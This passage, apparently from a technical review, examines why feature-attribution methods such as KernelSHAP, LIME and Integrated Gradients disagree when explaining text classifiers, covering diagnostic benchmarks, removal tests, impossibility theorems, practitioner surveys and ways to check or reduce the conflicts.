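Here $r_A$ is the correlation between two runs of method A, $r_B$ is the same for method B, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the two methods without noise. If two runs of KernelSHAP correlate at 0.5 and the other method has no randomness, the expected correlation between the methods is at most 0.71, even if they would agree perfectly without noise.

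On AG News, KernelSHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were between 0.2 and 0.4. The formula is only approximate for ranks, but it implies that noise alone could lower the correlation with a gradient method to 0.3 only if two runs of KernelSHAP correlated at about 0.09. That seems unlikely, because additional masks hardly changed the scores. Sampling noise was probably one cause of the low agreement on AG News, but not the main one.

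Other settings can't be matched because only one of the methods has them. Gradient has no baseline, and KernelSHAP has no bandwidth. The researcher can instead try several reasonable values of such a setting and compare how much the method's rankings change with how much they differ from the other method's. If LIME's rankings at two reasonable bandwidths differ from each other as much as either differs from KernelSHAP's, the gap between LIME and KernelSHAP isn't evidence that the methods themselves differ.

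## Which method is right when they disagree?

No method does best on every test. Which one does best depends on the classifier, on how a gradient method reduces its vectors to scores, and on how the test changes the text. Mathematical results also show that a list of scores can reveal only so much about a complex classifier. Narrower questions, such as how the output changes when one word is removed, have answers that can be checked.

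### Agreement as a test of quality

Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of word importance, such as gradient scores. With an LSTM, Kendall's tau between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for IMDb reviews and only about 0.1 for posts about baseball and hockey. With a classifier that processed each word separately and averaged the results, it was about 0.65 on both datasets. Jain and Wallace took the low values as evidence against attention as an explanation.

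Anyone who rejects attention for agreeing too little with gradients would also have to reject LIME or Integrated Gradients. For sentence pairs from SNLI, tau between attention and gradients was between 0.36 and 0.42. In a later experiment with a very similar LSTM and the same dataset, tau between LIME and Integrated Gradients was only 0.27. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in detail.

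Using agreement as a test assumes that there is one ideal ranking, which better methods come closer to. Neely and colleagues doubt this, because several rankings may be equally faithful. Even if one ideal ranking existed, low agreement would show only that at most one method comes close to it, not which one.

For the three-word review, Gradient × Input and KernelSHAP rank the words differently, but both are faithful to the model. Each Gradient × Input score is exactly the amount by which the output falls when that word alone is missing, and each KernelSHAP score is exactly the word's average contribution over all orders in which the words can be added.

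High agreement between methods is also weak evidence that they are right. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that the usual axioms for attribution methods, such as completeness and a zero score for features with no influence, tend to produce similar attributions. So two methods may agree because their designers chose the same axioms, even if those axioms don't suit the user's question. Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation measures quality only when the true ranking is known, and recommend diagnostic tests instead.

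### Diagnostic tests

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared methods on three tasks: e-SNLI sentence pairs, long film reviews and tweets. For each task they trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. They scored every method on five properties:

- Human agreement is the overlap with the words that people marked as important.
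- Confidence indication is how well the scores predict the model's confidence.
- Faithfulness is how fast the model's performance falls as mask tokens replace 10%, 20% and eventually all of the words, starting with the highest-scoring ones.
- Rationale consistency is whether models with similar internal activations get similar explanations for the same text.
- Dataset consistency is whether texts that produce similar activations in one model get similar explanations.

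Atanasova and colleagues then averaged the five results on a scale from 0 to 1. A gradient-based method came first or second in all nine combinations of task and model, and LIME came first in two. These are some of the averages for BERT:

| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Gradient × Input, L2 norm | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gradient × Input, mean | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
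| LIME | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Shapley values by sampling | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are best, but the table supports this only for the versions that score a word by a vector's length. The mean version of Gradient × Input is the usual dot product divided by the number of dimensions, so both rank the words in the same order. On BERT, the mean version did worse than LIME on all three tasks and worse than random scores on film reviews.

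The average also doesn't clearly show which method is right. Human agreement measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Confidence indication suits LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling because they compute scores from changes in the model's confidence. On film reviews, random scores beat Shapley sampling, which suggests that some of the five properties reward things other than accuracy. The faithfulness property is more relevant here, and gradient-based methods did best on it too, but the comparison left out Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and KernelSHAP.

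Two years later, a smaller experiment led to nearly the opposite advice. In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to recognize misogynous tweets in English and Italian. They compared Gradient, Integrated Gradients, a version of SHAP, and Sampling-and-Occlusion, which removes a word while varying the words around it. They checked the scores by removing each word in turn and recording how the predicted probability changed.

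Attanasio and colleagues' English classifier wrongly labels "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Removing "woman" lowers the probability of that label by 0.48, while removing any other word changes it by no more than about 0.01. SHAP gives "woman" a score of 0.78 and Sampling-and-Occlusion gives it 0.52, both far higher than for any other word. Gradient gives it 0.27, barely more than the 0.25 it gives "smart". Integrated Gradients gives it −0.20, which would mean the word counts against the label. Based on examples like this one, the researchers recommend SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion, and call the gradient methods inconsistent.

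The paper's own results support Gradient more than this advice suggests. For seven texts, the paper lists each token's scores and the effect of removing it. When tokens are ranked by absolute score, Gradient puts the token with the largest effect first in six of the seven texts, as does Sampling-and-Occlusion. SHAP does so in five and Integrated Gradients in only two. Gradient ranks tokens well, but its scores have no signs and no clear gaps between them. Seven short texts are too few to rank the top three methods, but they are evidence against the version of Integrated Gradients used here.

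The two papers' findings therefore conflict less than their recommendations do. Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient norms work well on BERT, and the misogyny examples don't contradict that. Attanasio and colleagues also used their own expectations as the human standard, and their check, which removes one word at a time, closely resembles how Sampling-and-Occlusion calculates its scores.

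### Tests that remove words

Both papers test faithfulness by removing words and checking how much the output changes, since removing an important word should change it more than removing an unimportant one. The result can depend on how many words the test removes.

In the three-word review, Gradient × Input ranks "film" first, and KernelSHAP ranks the two praise words first. Gradient × Input does better if the test removes one word, because the output falls from 1.1 to 1.0 without "film" and stays at 1.1 without "superb". KernelSHAP does better if the test removes two words, because the output falls to 0.1 without the two praise words but only to 1.0 without "film" and one praise word.

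The result also depends on what the test puts in place of the removed features. Han and colleagues showed this on the tabular data they had used to test their function approximation framework. For 100 test cases, they took the features each method rated most or least important and either set them to zero or added Gaussian noise. If a method is good, changing the features it rates most important should change the output a lot, while changing those it rates least important should have little effect.

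When the test replaced features with zeros, LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input and occlusion did best. When the test added noise, Gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The pattern held for both datasets and the different models.

The earlier linear example, with weights of 2 and 0.5 and feature values of 0.1 and 3, shows why. Setting each feature to zero changes the output by 0.2 and 1.5 respectively, so the second feature looks more important, which matches KernelSHAP's ranking. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature typically changes the output by 0.2 and 0.05, so the first feature looks more important, which matches Gradient's ranking. Each method's ranking agrees with only one test, although both methods describe the model perfectly.

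Gradient norms beat both LIME and Shapley values in Atanasova and colleagues' faithfulness test, even though the test removes words, as LIME and Shapley values do. On text, a method apparently isn't guaranteed to score well just because it alters the input in the same way as the test. Sampling error and interactions between words also affect the scores.

Removal tests, like surrogate methods, produce unusual texts, so performance may fall because the text is strange rather than because the words are missing. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models instead stayed confident after losing most of their input, even when the few remaining tokens looked nonsensical to people.

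### Retraining without the top words

One remedy is to remove the highest-scoring words from every text in the dataset and train a new classifier on what is left, so that texts with gaps match its training data. If the new classifier is much less accurate than the original, the removed words must have carried information that the rest of the text lacks.

Hooker and colleagues introduced this test for image classifiers in 2019. As Neely and colleagues report, gradient-based methods did no better than random rankings. Madsen and colleagues (2021) adapted the test to LSTM text classifiers, removing tokens over several rounds. Bastings and colleagues report that Madsen's team found that a method's performance depends on the task.

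The main objection is that retraining produces a different classifier from the one the scores describe. Suppose the original classifier relies only on "superb", but reviews with "superb" nearly always also contain "moving". A faithful method scores "superb" highest. After that word is removed, the new classifier learns to use "moving" and loses almost no accuracy, so the faithful method fails the test.

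Several rounds of removal help with this, because the next round can find and remove "moving". But from the second round on, the test evaluates explanations of the retrained classifier rather than the original. The gaps can also reveal the label, because their positions depend on the original classifier's scores, and a new classifier might learn from where the words are missing.

### Planted shortcuts

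In their planted-token tests, Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by deciding in advance what the classifier should rely on. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them at random positions in copies of real texts, and set the labels according to a rule. These altered texts made the dataset 20% larger. The rules were of three kinds:

- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a particular second token is also present.
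- The order of two tokens determines the label.

For the two-token rules, they also put one of the tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels. This made it harder for the classifier to treat any unfamiliar token as a signal.

They then checked that the classifiers had learned the rules. On test texts where every label followed the rule, the classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time. Classifiers trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The planted tokens were therefore the only useful cue in those texts, and a faithful method should rank them at the top.

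Bastings and colleagues applied the three rules to three datasets, giving nine tests for each type of classifier. The table shows the average share of planted tokens that each of four methods ranked at the top, with settings that worked well for that method.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.61 | 0.98 |

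Gradient was the worst of the four on the LSTM and the best on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because of its residual connections, which let information bypass a layer. LIME never came first, but it was the only method that did about equally well on both classifiers. That makes it a reasonable choice for developers who can't test the methods on their own classifier.

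On the LSTM, Gradient usually found single planted tokens in film reviews but only about half of the tokens in the two-token tests, which suggests that it often found one and missed the other. How far down the ranking a method places the missed token also matters. On Wikipedia comments with the ordered-pair rule, Gradient found slightly more of the tokens with the mean (60%) than with the L2 norm (56%). But to see both planted tokens, a developer would have had to read down to the 21st token on average with the mean, and only to the 13th with the norm.

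Like Bastings and colleagues, Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient norms did well for BERT and the dot product did badly. For LSTMs, however, Atanasova and colleagues found norms clearly better than the dot product, while Bastings and colleagues found the reverse. The studies used different texts and measured different things, so it isn't clear which result would hold for another LSTM.

The test has a right answer because a simple rule fixes the label, but that simplicity is also its main limitation, since a real review usually contains several overlapping cues. Planting tokens could not settle whether "superb" or "film" should come first in the three-word review. Planted tokens may also suit Gradient unusually well, because swapping one for its counterpart can reverse the prediction, and slopes may be steep where the prediction changes so abruptly. Bastings and colleagues caution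 that other shortcuts or model sizes might give different results, and they did not test KernelSHAP or SmoothGrad.

Results on newer language models can't yet be combined into a single ranking, because *XAI-Units*, *GrAInS* and *Jacobian Scopes* used different tests and different sets of methods. The best methods in *XAI-Units* were two that delete features, while *GrAInS* and *Jacobian Scopes* differ on the value of integrating gradients.

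### What the scores can't reveal

Better tests might still produce a clearer winner. But some limits apply to any method of a given kind, however carefully someone computes it.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model responds to small changes in one feature. The user must choose between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, using only the attribution. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

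For any such method, and any rule the user might follow,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly switching to the second, each in the worst case over all models for which that hypothesis is true. Ignoring the attribution and flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit, so no way of interpreting the scores has a better worst-case guarantee than guessing.

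The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the range of small changes. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are usually rich enough.

For example, the one-feature models $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = 4x - 3x^2$ both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But at the input, the first model has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −2. Completeness ties the score to the total change from the baseline, and a flexible model can produce any total without changing its behaviour near the input.

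The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values, which are complete and linear, but not Gradient, Gradient × Input, SmoothGrad or LIME. Bilodeau and colleagues show that Gradient can be a reliable test of whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. For larger changes, it can fail too.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a class of models, so it doesn't imply that the scores for a particular trained classifier are no better than random. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at typical cases. For a simple family of one-feature models with a random coefficient, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction for the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

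They also trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections. They used each method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

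These experiments didn't include text classifiers, and the theorem doesn't apply directly to whole words, since a word is either present or absent. But the same ambiguity exists for words. Suppose a second classifier scores the three-word review with the formula $0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 0.1\,x_3$. Both classifiers output 1.1 for the full review, and KernelSHAP assigns the words 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 in both cases. Yet removing "superb" lowers the second classifier's output by 0.5 and leaves the original's unchanged. Someone who sees only the KernelSHAP scores can't tell whether removing the word would change the output.

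In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask the broader question of whether an explanation reveals anything about the model's behaviour on other inputs. They imagine a user who knows what class of functions the model belongs to and what it outputs for one input. For this user, an explanation is informative if it narrows down the outputs the model could give on a random sample of other inputs.

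For complex classes of models, common explanations fail this requirement. A gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, even if its steepness is limited. It becomes informative if the rate at which the slope changes is also limited. SHAP scores are informative for decision trees only if their depth is limited. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

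The proof for gradients alters the function in a tiny region around the explained input. This can give the function any gradient at that input without changing its output at any of the sampled points. So the user can't rule out any behavior at those points from the gradient alone, unless they already know that the function is too smooth to be altered this way.

This standard is demanding because it requires certainty about a class that includes some very odd functions. A straight line with microscopic ripples is enough to make gradients uninformative, though training may rarely produce such a function. Still, the worry has some practical basis, because Smilkov and colleagues saw the derivatives of an image classifier swing widely between images that looked identical. Günther and colleagues prove their results for tabular data and leave text to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations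 can be useful hints for debugging a model, and direct their warning at high-risk decisions.

*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features with overlapping information can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose one classifier relies more on "superb" and an equally accurate one relies more on "moving". A ranking that orders the two words (complete) and stays the same for both classifiers (stable) must be wrong about one of them (not faithful). The proof rules out a single ranking with all three properties for a whole group of similar models, but it does not rule out a faithful ranking for one trained classifier.

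### Questions with checkable answers

Bilodeau and colleagues don't conclude that models are impossible to understand. Their advice is to state the question precisely and then run the model on the inputs that answer it. For a single numerical feature, they give a formula for how well this works. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of more than $\varepsilon$ within a range $\delta$. With *n* randomly chosen values, a simple test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

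$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs of the model are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten features require about 20,000 runs for a probability above 90%.

With text, the simplest questions take even less computation. To see how a prediction changes without a certain word, one can remove the word and rerun the classifier. For a text of 44 different words, testing every word this way takes 45 runs, including one for the full text. Testing every pair as well brings the total to 991, still far fewer than LIME's default of 5,000.

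These answers are exact, but only for the question asked. A user who tests only single words in the three-word review will miss the joint effect of the two praise words. The answers also depend on whether the user deletes the word or replaces it with a mask token, so the question must include that choice.

"Which word mattered most?" has no checkable answer until the user defines "mattered", and that definition determines which method is right. In the three-word review, Gradient × Input is right about the effect of removing one word, and KernelSHAP is right about a word's average contribution.

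## What can a user do when two explanations conflict?

When two explanations conflict, a user can first decide what the scores should measure, then check that both methods ran with comparable settings. This helps more than averaging the explanations or picking the more convincing one, since those rarely resolve the conflict. In practice, people tend to rely on reputation, habit or intuition.

### What practitioners do

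After their interviews about what counts as disagreement, Krishna and colleagues ran an online experiment on how people resolve it. The paper's introduction lists 24 participants, but its account of the experiment lists 25, with 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of a neural network's risk predictions for criminal defendants. Each pair came from two of the six methods, and bar charts showed the scores each method gave to all seven features. Participants rated how much the two explanations agreed. If they saw any disagreement, they chose one explanation to rely on or answered "it depends".

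Participants said the charts mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of responses. This figure is high given that, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers had chosen for each pair of methods the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation.

When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and Gradient × Input 7% of the time. They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. (The 66.7% presumably counts only the pairs that included KernelSHAP, since the two figures add up to more than 100%.)

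About a third of the reasons participants gave for choosing a method concerned its theory or publication date. One participant favoured Integrated Gradients because it "came after gradients and paper shows improvements". Another third of the reasons were based on intuition about the features, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. Familiarity accounted for a quarter of the reasons for choosing KernelSHAP.

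Hardly any of this bears on whether an explanation is right about the prediction. When an explanation matches intuition, that is a sign that it is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model. The preference for KernelSHAP may not carry over to text, since the most common reason for it was that SHAP suits tabular data.

Nineteen participants also described their everyday work, and 14 of them had run into conflicting explanations in it. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method or a well-documented package. Five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two used a measure of faithfulness. Krishna and colleagues' headline figure, that 86% use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, is therefore 12 of 14 people.

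A newer survey suggests that habits haven't changed much. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. As reasons for choosing their method, 53% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47% cited popularity and 29% cited rigorous research. For 44%, not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. Yet about three-quarters said the explanations had helped at least moderately, although people with good experiences may have been more likely to respond.

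### Averaging and voting

One participant in the experiment proposed to "combine both" explanations. Averaging them makes sense when both are noisy estimates of the same quantity. For example, averaging ten independent runs of KernelSHAP cuts the sampling error to about a third.

Averaging the scores makes less sense when the methods measure different things. In the three-word review, Gradient × Input gives "superb", "moving" and "film" scores of 0, 0 and 0.1, and KernelSHAP gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The averages are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1. Removing "superb" changes the output by 0, and its average contribution over all orders of adding the words is 0.5, so 0.25 matches neither quantity. It is instead the average effect of "superb" over texts of which exactly three-quarters contain "moving", which neither method was used to measure.

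Averaging ranks does worse. Gradient × Input ranks "film" first and the two praise words tied for second, so each praise word gets a rank of 2.5. KernelSHAP ranks the praise words tied for first, at 1.5 each, and "film" third. All three words then average a rank of 2, so the combined explanation rates them as equally important, which neither method did.

A vote among all six methods doesn't help, because three rank "film" first and three rank the praise words first. Adding occlusion would decide the vote for "film", while adding a second way of estimating Shapley values would decide it for the praise words. The result depends on how many similar versions of each method are included.

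Weighted averages are meant to improve on this. *AGREE* (Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) gives more weight to methods that agree with the others. The researchers combined LIME, two versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a method based on random forests. They tested the combined scores on eight datasets, including film reviews and spam messages, by using them as feature weights in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an item based on the most similar known items.

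The main version of Pirie and colleagues' method, which uses separate weights for each item, matched or beat a plain average of ranks on seven of the eight datasets. On film reviews its accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.66 for the plain average and 0.67 with no weights. On spam it was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for both alternatives. When they averaged the scores over a whole dataset, their method was no better than the plain average.

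These differences are small, and the test doesn't measure faithfulness. The nearest-neighbour classifier is a different model from the neural network that the scores describe, so good weights show that a word is useful for the task, not that the network used it. Weighting by agreement also favours the majority, even when those methods are similar and share the same weakness.

*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) chooses the weights by optimisation instead and reports better explanations of image classifiers. The best weights depended heavily on the model and varied a lot between images, so users can't adopt one fixed mixture. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, criticises such schemes for assuming that consensus is "always desirable and achievable". If an image classifier appears stable under one method but not under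 another, a composite score doesn't settle which result should decide whether to deploy it.

### Explaining one region at a time

Herbinger and colleagues look for the conditions under which the lists agree, rather than blending them. Their procedure repeatedly splits the possible inputs into regions so that interactions and dependencies between features matter as little as possible within each region.

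The three-word review shows why this can work. If "moving" is present, the formula reduces to $1 + 0.1\,x_3$, and if it is absent, to $x_1 + 0.1\,x_3$. Both are linear, so all six methods agree within each region. "Superb" scores 0 when "moving" is present and 1 when it is absent. The user can see from these two scores, but not from an average, that the praise words are redundant. But a real review has dozens of words that may interact, which could create far more regions than anyone would read.

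Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, adapted the idea to models that summarise news. They divided each article into groups of related sentences, had the model summarise each group, and explained each summary separately. Disagreement among four methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, fell significantly. However, each group is a new input with its own summary, so the explanations no longer describe how the model summarised the whole article. Some of the improvement could also come from chance overlap, since each explanation ranks fewer sentences.

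### Training classifiers whose explanations agree

A user can also change the classifier. Jukić and colleagues suspected that methods disagree because the vectors inside a classifier become entangled. After an LSTM or transformer has processed a sentence, the vector at each position may represent the whole sentence more than the word at that position, which makes it hard to trace importance back to single words.

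They tried two remedies during training. The first, conicity, penalises the classifier when the vectors at different positions all point in similar directions. The second, tying, penalises the distance between each position's final vector $h_t$ and the embedding $e_t$ of the token at that position:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

where *T* is the number of tokens. Jukić and colleagues trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT on four tasks, with five random starts each. Two were the film-review datasets SST-2 and IMDb. The other two were telling subjective from objective film snippets and telling questions about people from questions about things. The table shows the average Pearson's *r* over all pairs of four methods: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP.

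| Dataset | BiLSTM | BiLSTM with tying | DistilBERT | DistilBERT with tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| SST-2 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Question type | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| IMDb | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.51 |

Tying raised agreement everywhere and lowered the F1 score on test texts by at most 0.03. Conicity was less reliable. It raised *r* to 0.98 for the BiLSTM on question types but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.64 on IMDb, and made almost no difference to DistilBERT on two of the four tasks.

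The researchers also grouped texts by how often the classifier got them right over five rounds of training. It got easy texts right every time, ambiguous ones two or three times, and hard ones never. The methods agreed most on ambiguous texts, though one might expect them to agree most on easy ones. On SST-2 without tying, *r* was 0.24 for easy texts, 0.30 for hard ones and 0.36 for ambiguous ones. Tying raised agreement in all three groups.

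Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for its label that small changes hardly affect the output, which leaves gradient-based methods with little to go on. The two praise words in the toy review have this effect on a small scale. For a user, it means that conflicting explanations are not in themselves a sign of a doubtful prediction. (The five medical abstracts discussed earlier pointed the other way, but five texts are weak evidence.)

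*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training the classifier so that its explanations agree. The training objective combines classification error with a penalty for low correlation between Gradient and Integrated Gradients explanations, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's share. Schwarzschild and co-authors tested this on three tabular datasets, on bank marketing, house prices and electricity, with six or seven features each.

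With $\lambda = 0.5$, Gradient and Integrated Gradients put 96% of feature pairs in the same order on the housing data, up from 87%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56% to 79%, where chance would give 50%. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three tabular datasets, so there was still a reason to use them instead of a linear model.

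### Did the explanations become more faithful?

Neither experiment shows that they did. Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true importance scores to compare with, and that treating agreement as a sign of quality assumes most of the methods are already close to the truth. Their four methods are also closely related. DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP gave identical scores on the BiLSTM even without the penalties. The researchers left out LIME because it would have taken too long, so the results don't show whether tying brings surrogate and gradient methods closer together.

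Tying could still plausibly help. If each position's vector stays close to its own word, the words' contributions may be easier to separate, and a list of scores would lose less information. One could test this by planting shortcut tokens and checking whether the methods find them more often in the tied classifiers, but Jukić and colleagues didn't.

Schwarzschild and co-authors checked whether their training had made the explanations meaningless. They added random features that couldn't help with the prediction and counted how often at least one ranked among the five most important. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with the agreement penalty, compared with over 98% for random rankings. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the penalty reduced the figure from 43.1% to below 1%. These results show that the methods can identify useless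 features, which is reassuring, but not that they rank the useful ones correctly.

The agreement penalty also made the networks closer to linear, which should make any list of scores describe them better. But when the researchers used another penalty to make networks about as linear, agreement hardly improved. This may be because Gradient and Integrated Gradients give different scores even for a linear model.

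Retraining produces a different classifier. Removing the product term from the toy model makes all six methods give the same scores, but it also changes the model's output for the full review from 1.1 to 2.1. The new scores therefore don't explain why the original model gave 1.1. Developers who are still building a classifier can train it for agreement, but this can't resolve a conflict between explanations of a prediction that an existing classifier has already made.

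### Choosing the question first

One participant in Krishna and colleagues' experiment wrote that the choice between explanations depends on whether one wants to compare with a baseline or describe the model's immediate local behaviour. This fits the mathematics well. The table extends this approach to other questions and gives the answer for "superb" in the three-word review.

| Question | What to run | Answer for "superb" |
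|---|---|---|
| What if this word were absent? | Remove it and rerun the classifier | 0 |
| What if both praise words were absent? | Remove both and rerun | The output falls by 1.0 |
| How sensitive is the output to small changes in the word's embedding? | Gradient, or SmoothGrad for an average over a small area | 0 |
| How much of the change from a baseline belongs to this word? | Integrated Gradients or KernelSHAP | 0.5 |
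| What does the word add, on average, in shortened versions of the text? | LIME, with a stated bandwidth | 0.41 |

LIME and KernelSHAP delete several words at once, so a user who wants to know what happens without one particular word can test this more directly by removing only that word. A moderator who needs to know whether a post would have stayed up without a certain sentence can delete the sentence and run the classifier again. A developer who suspects that the name "eastwood" sways a review classifier can replace it with another name.

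Sensitivity to small changes is useful to developers, though readers of an explanation seldom have it in mind. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two words' embeddings estimates how the output would change if one word replaced the other, so developers can find promising substitutions with a single backward pass. The estimate can be badly wrong when the embeddings are far apart, so they should then run the classifier on those substitutions.

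Integrated Gradients suits a user who wants to account for the classifier's whole score, because its word attributions add up to the difference between the score for the text and the score for the baseline. The user has to specify the baseline, and it should make sense for the question.

It is best to choose the question before looking at any scores, because someone who has seen both lists can easily find a question that justifies whichever list looks more plausible.

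### Checking that a conflict is real

Even two methods that suit the same question can conflict because of their settings. Sarpong and Commey propose three checks before anyone reports that two methods disagree:

1. Confirm that both explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or word pieces.
2. Compare their baselines and the way they represent missing features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by running it again with a larger budget of samples or points.

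Suppose a user wants to divide the score of the three-word review among its words and runs KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients. KernelSHAP deletes words and explains the probability. Integrated Gradients starts from padding tokens and explains the logit, which is the toy model's *f*. Suppose also that the padding token's embedding is 0.9, close to the value of 1 for a real word. The top two rows of the table show the user's initial results.

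| Run | "superb" | "moving" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, probability | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.021 |
| Integrated Gradients, logit, padding baseline, 20 points | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP, logit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Integrated Gradients, logit, zero baseline, 20 points | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.100 |
| Integrated Gradients, logit, zero baseline, 200 points | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.100 |

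KernelSHAP ranks "film" last, while Integrated Gradients ranks it first. Both methods score whole words, but they explain different outputs of the classifier. Rerunning KernelSHAP on the logit, which Integrated Gradients explains, changes the size of KernelSHAP's scores, but the two methods still disagree about "film".

The two methods disagree because they use different baselines. Integrated Gradients started from three padding tokens, which score 1.08, almost as much as the review's 1.1, so it divided only 0.02 among the words. KernelSHAP started from an empty text, which scores 0. With a baseline of zero, which is how the toy model represents a missing word, Integrated Gradients also ranks "film" last.

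The remaining difference of 0.025 for each praise word comes from numerical error rather than a conflict between the two methods' explanations of the review. The error comes from using only 20 points, and using 200 nearly removes it. KernelSHAP has no sampling error here because a three-word text has only eight possible masks, and the method can use them all.

KernelSHAP can't try every mask on a real 44-word review, so the user has to rerun it with a new seed and several times as many masks, and disregard gaps between the two methods that are no larger than the differences between runs. To match the baselines, the user may also have to make KernelSHAP replace words with the padding token instead of deleting them. If a clear gap remains, the two methods are probably dividing an interaction between words differently. The user can then take the two or three words on which the methods differ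 most and run the classifier with each combination of them removed, which takes at most eight runs.

Whoever receives the scores can repeat these checks only if the settings come with them. Sarpong and Commey therefore propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions:

- On the question, it asks for the model and the output explained, the units and how they are displayed, and the baseline.
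- On the method, it asks how missing features are represented, which path or sampling scheme the method follows, which mathematical guarantees hold, and how large the approximation error is, with the random seeds.
- On the evidence, it asks for a sanity check, such as whether the scores change when the model's weights are randomised, for measures of faithfulness and stability, and for known weaknesses that apply.

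The checklist is a proposal, not an established standard, and most users would find it too much to answer all ten items in full. Even a short note would help, such as this one for the last row of the table: "logit for positive; whole words; zero baseline; straight path with 200 points; scores add up to 1.095 out of 1.1". With the padding baseline, the note would have ended with "0.01995 out of 0.02", which would have shown readers that there was almost nothing to explain.
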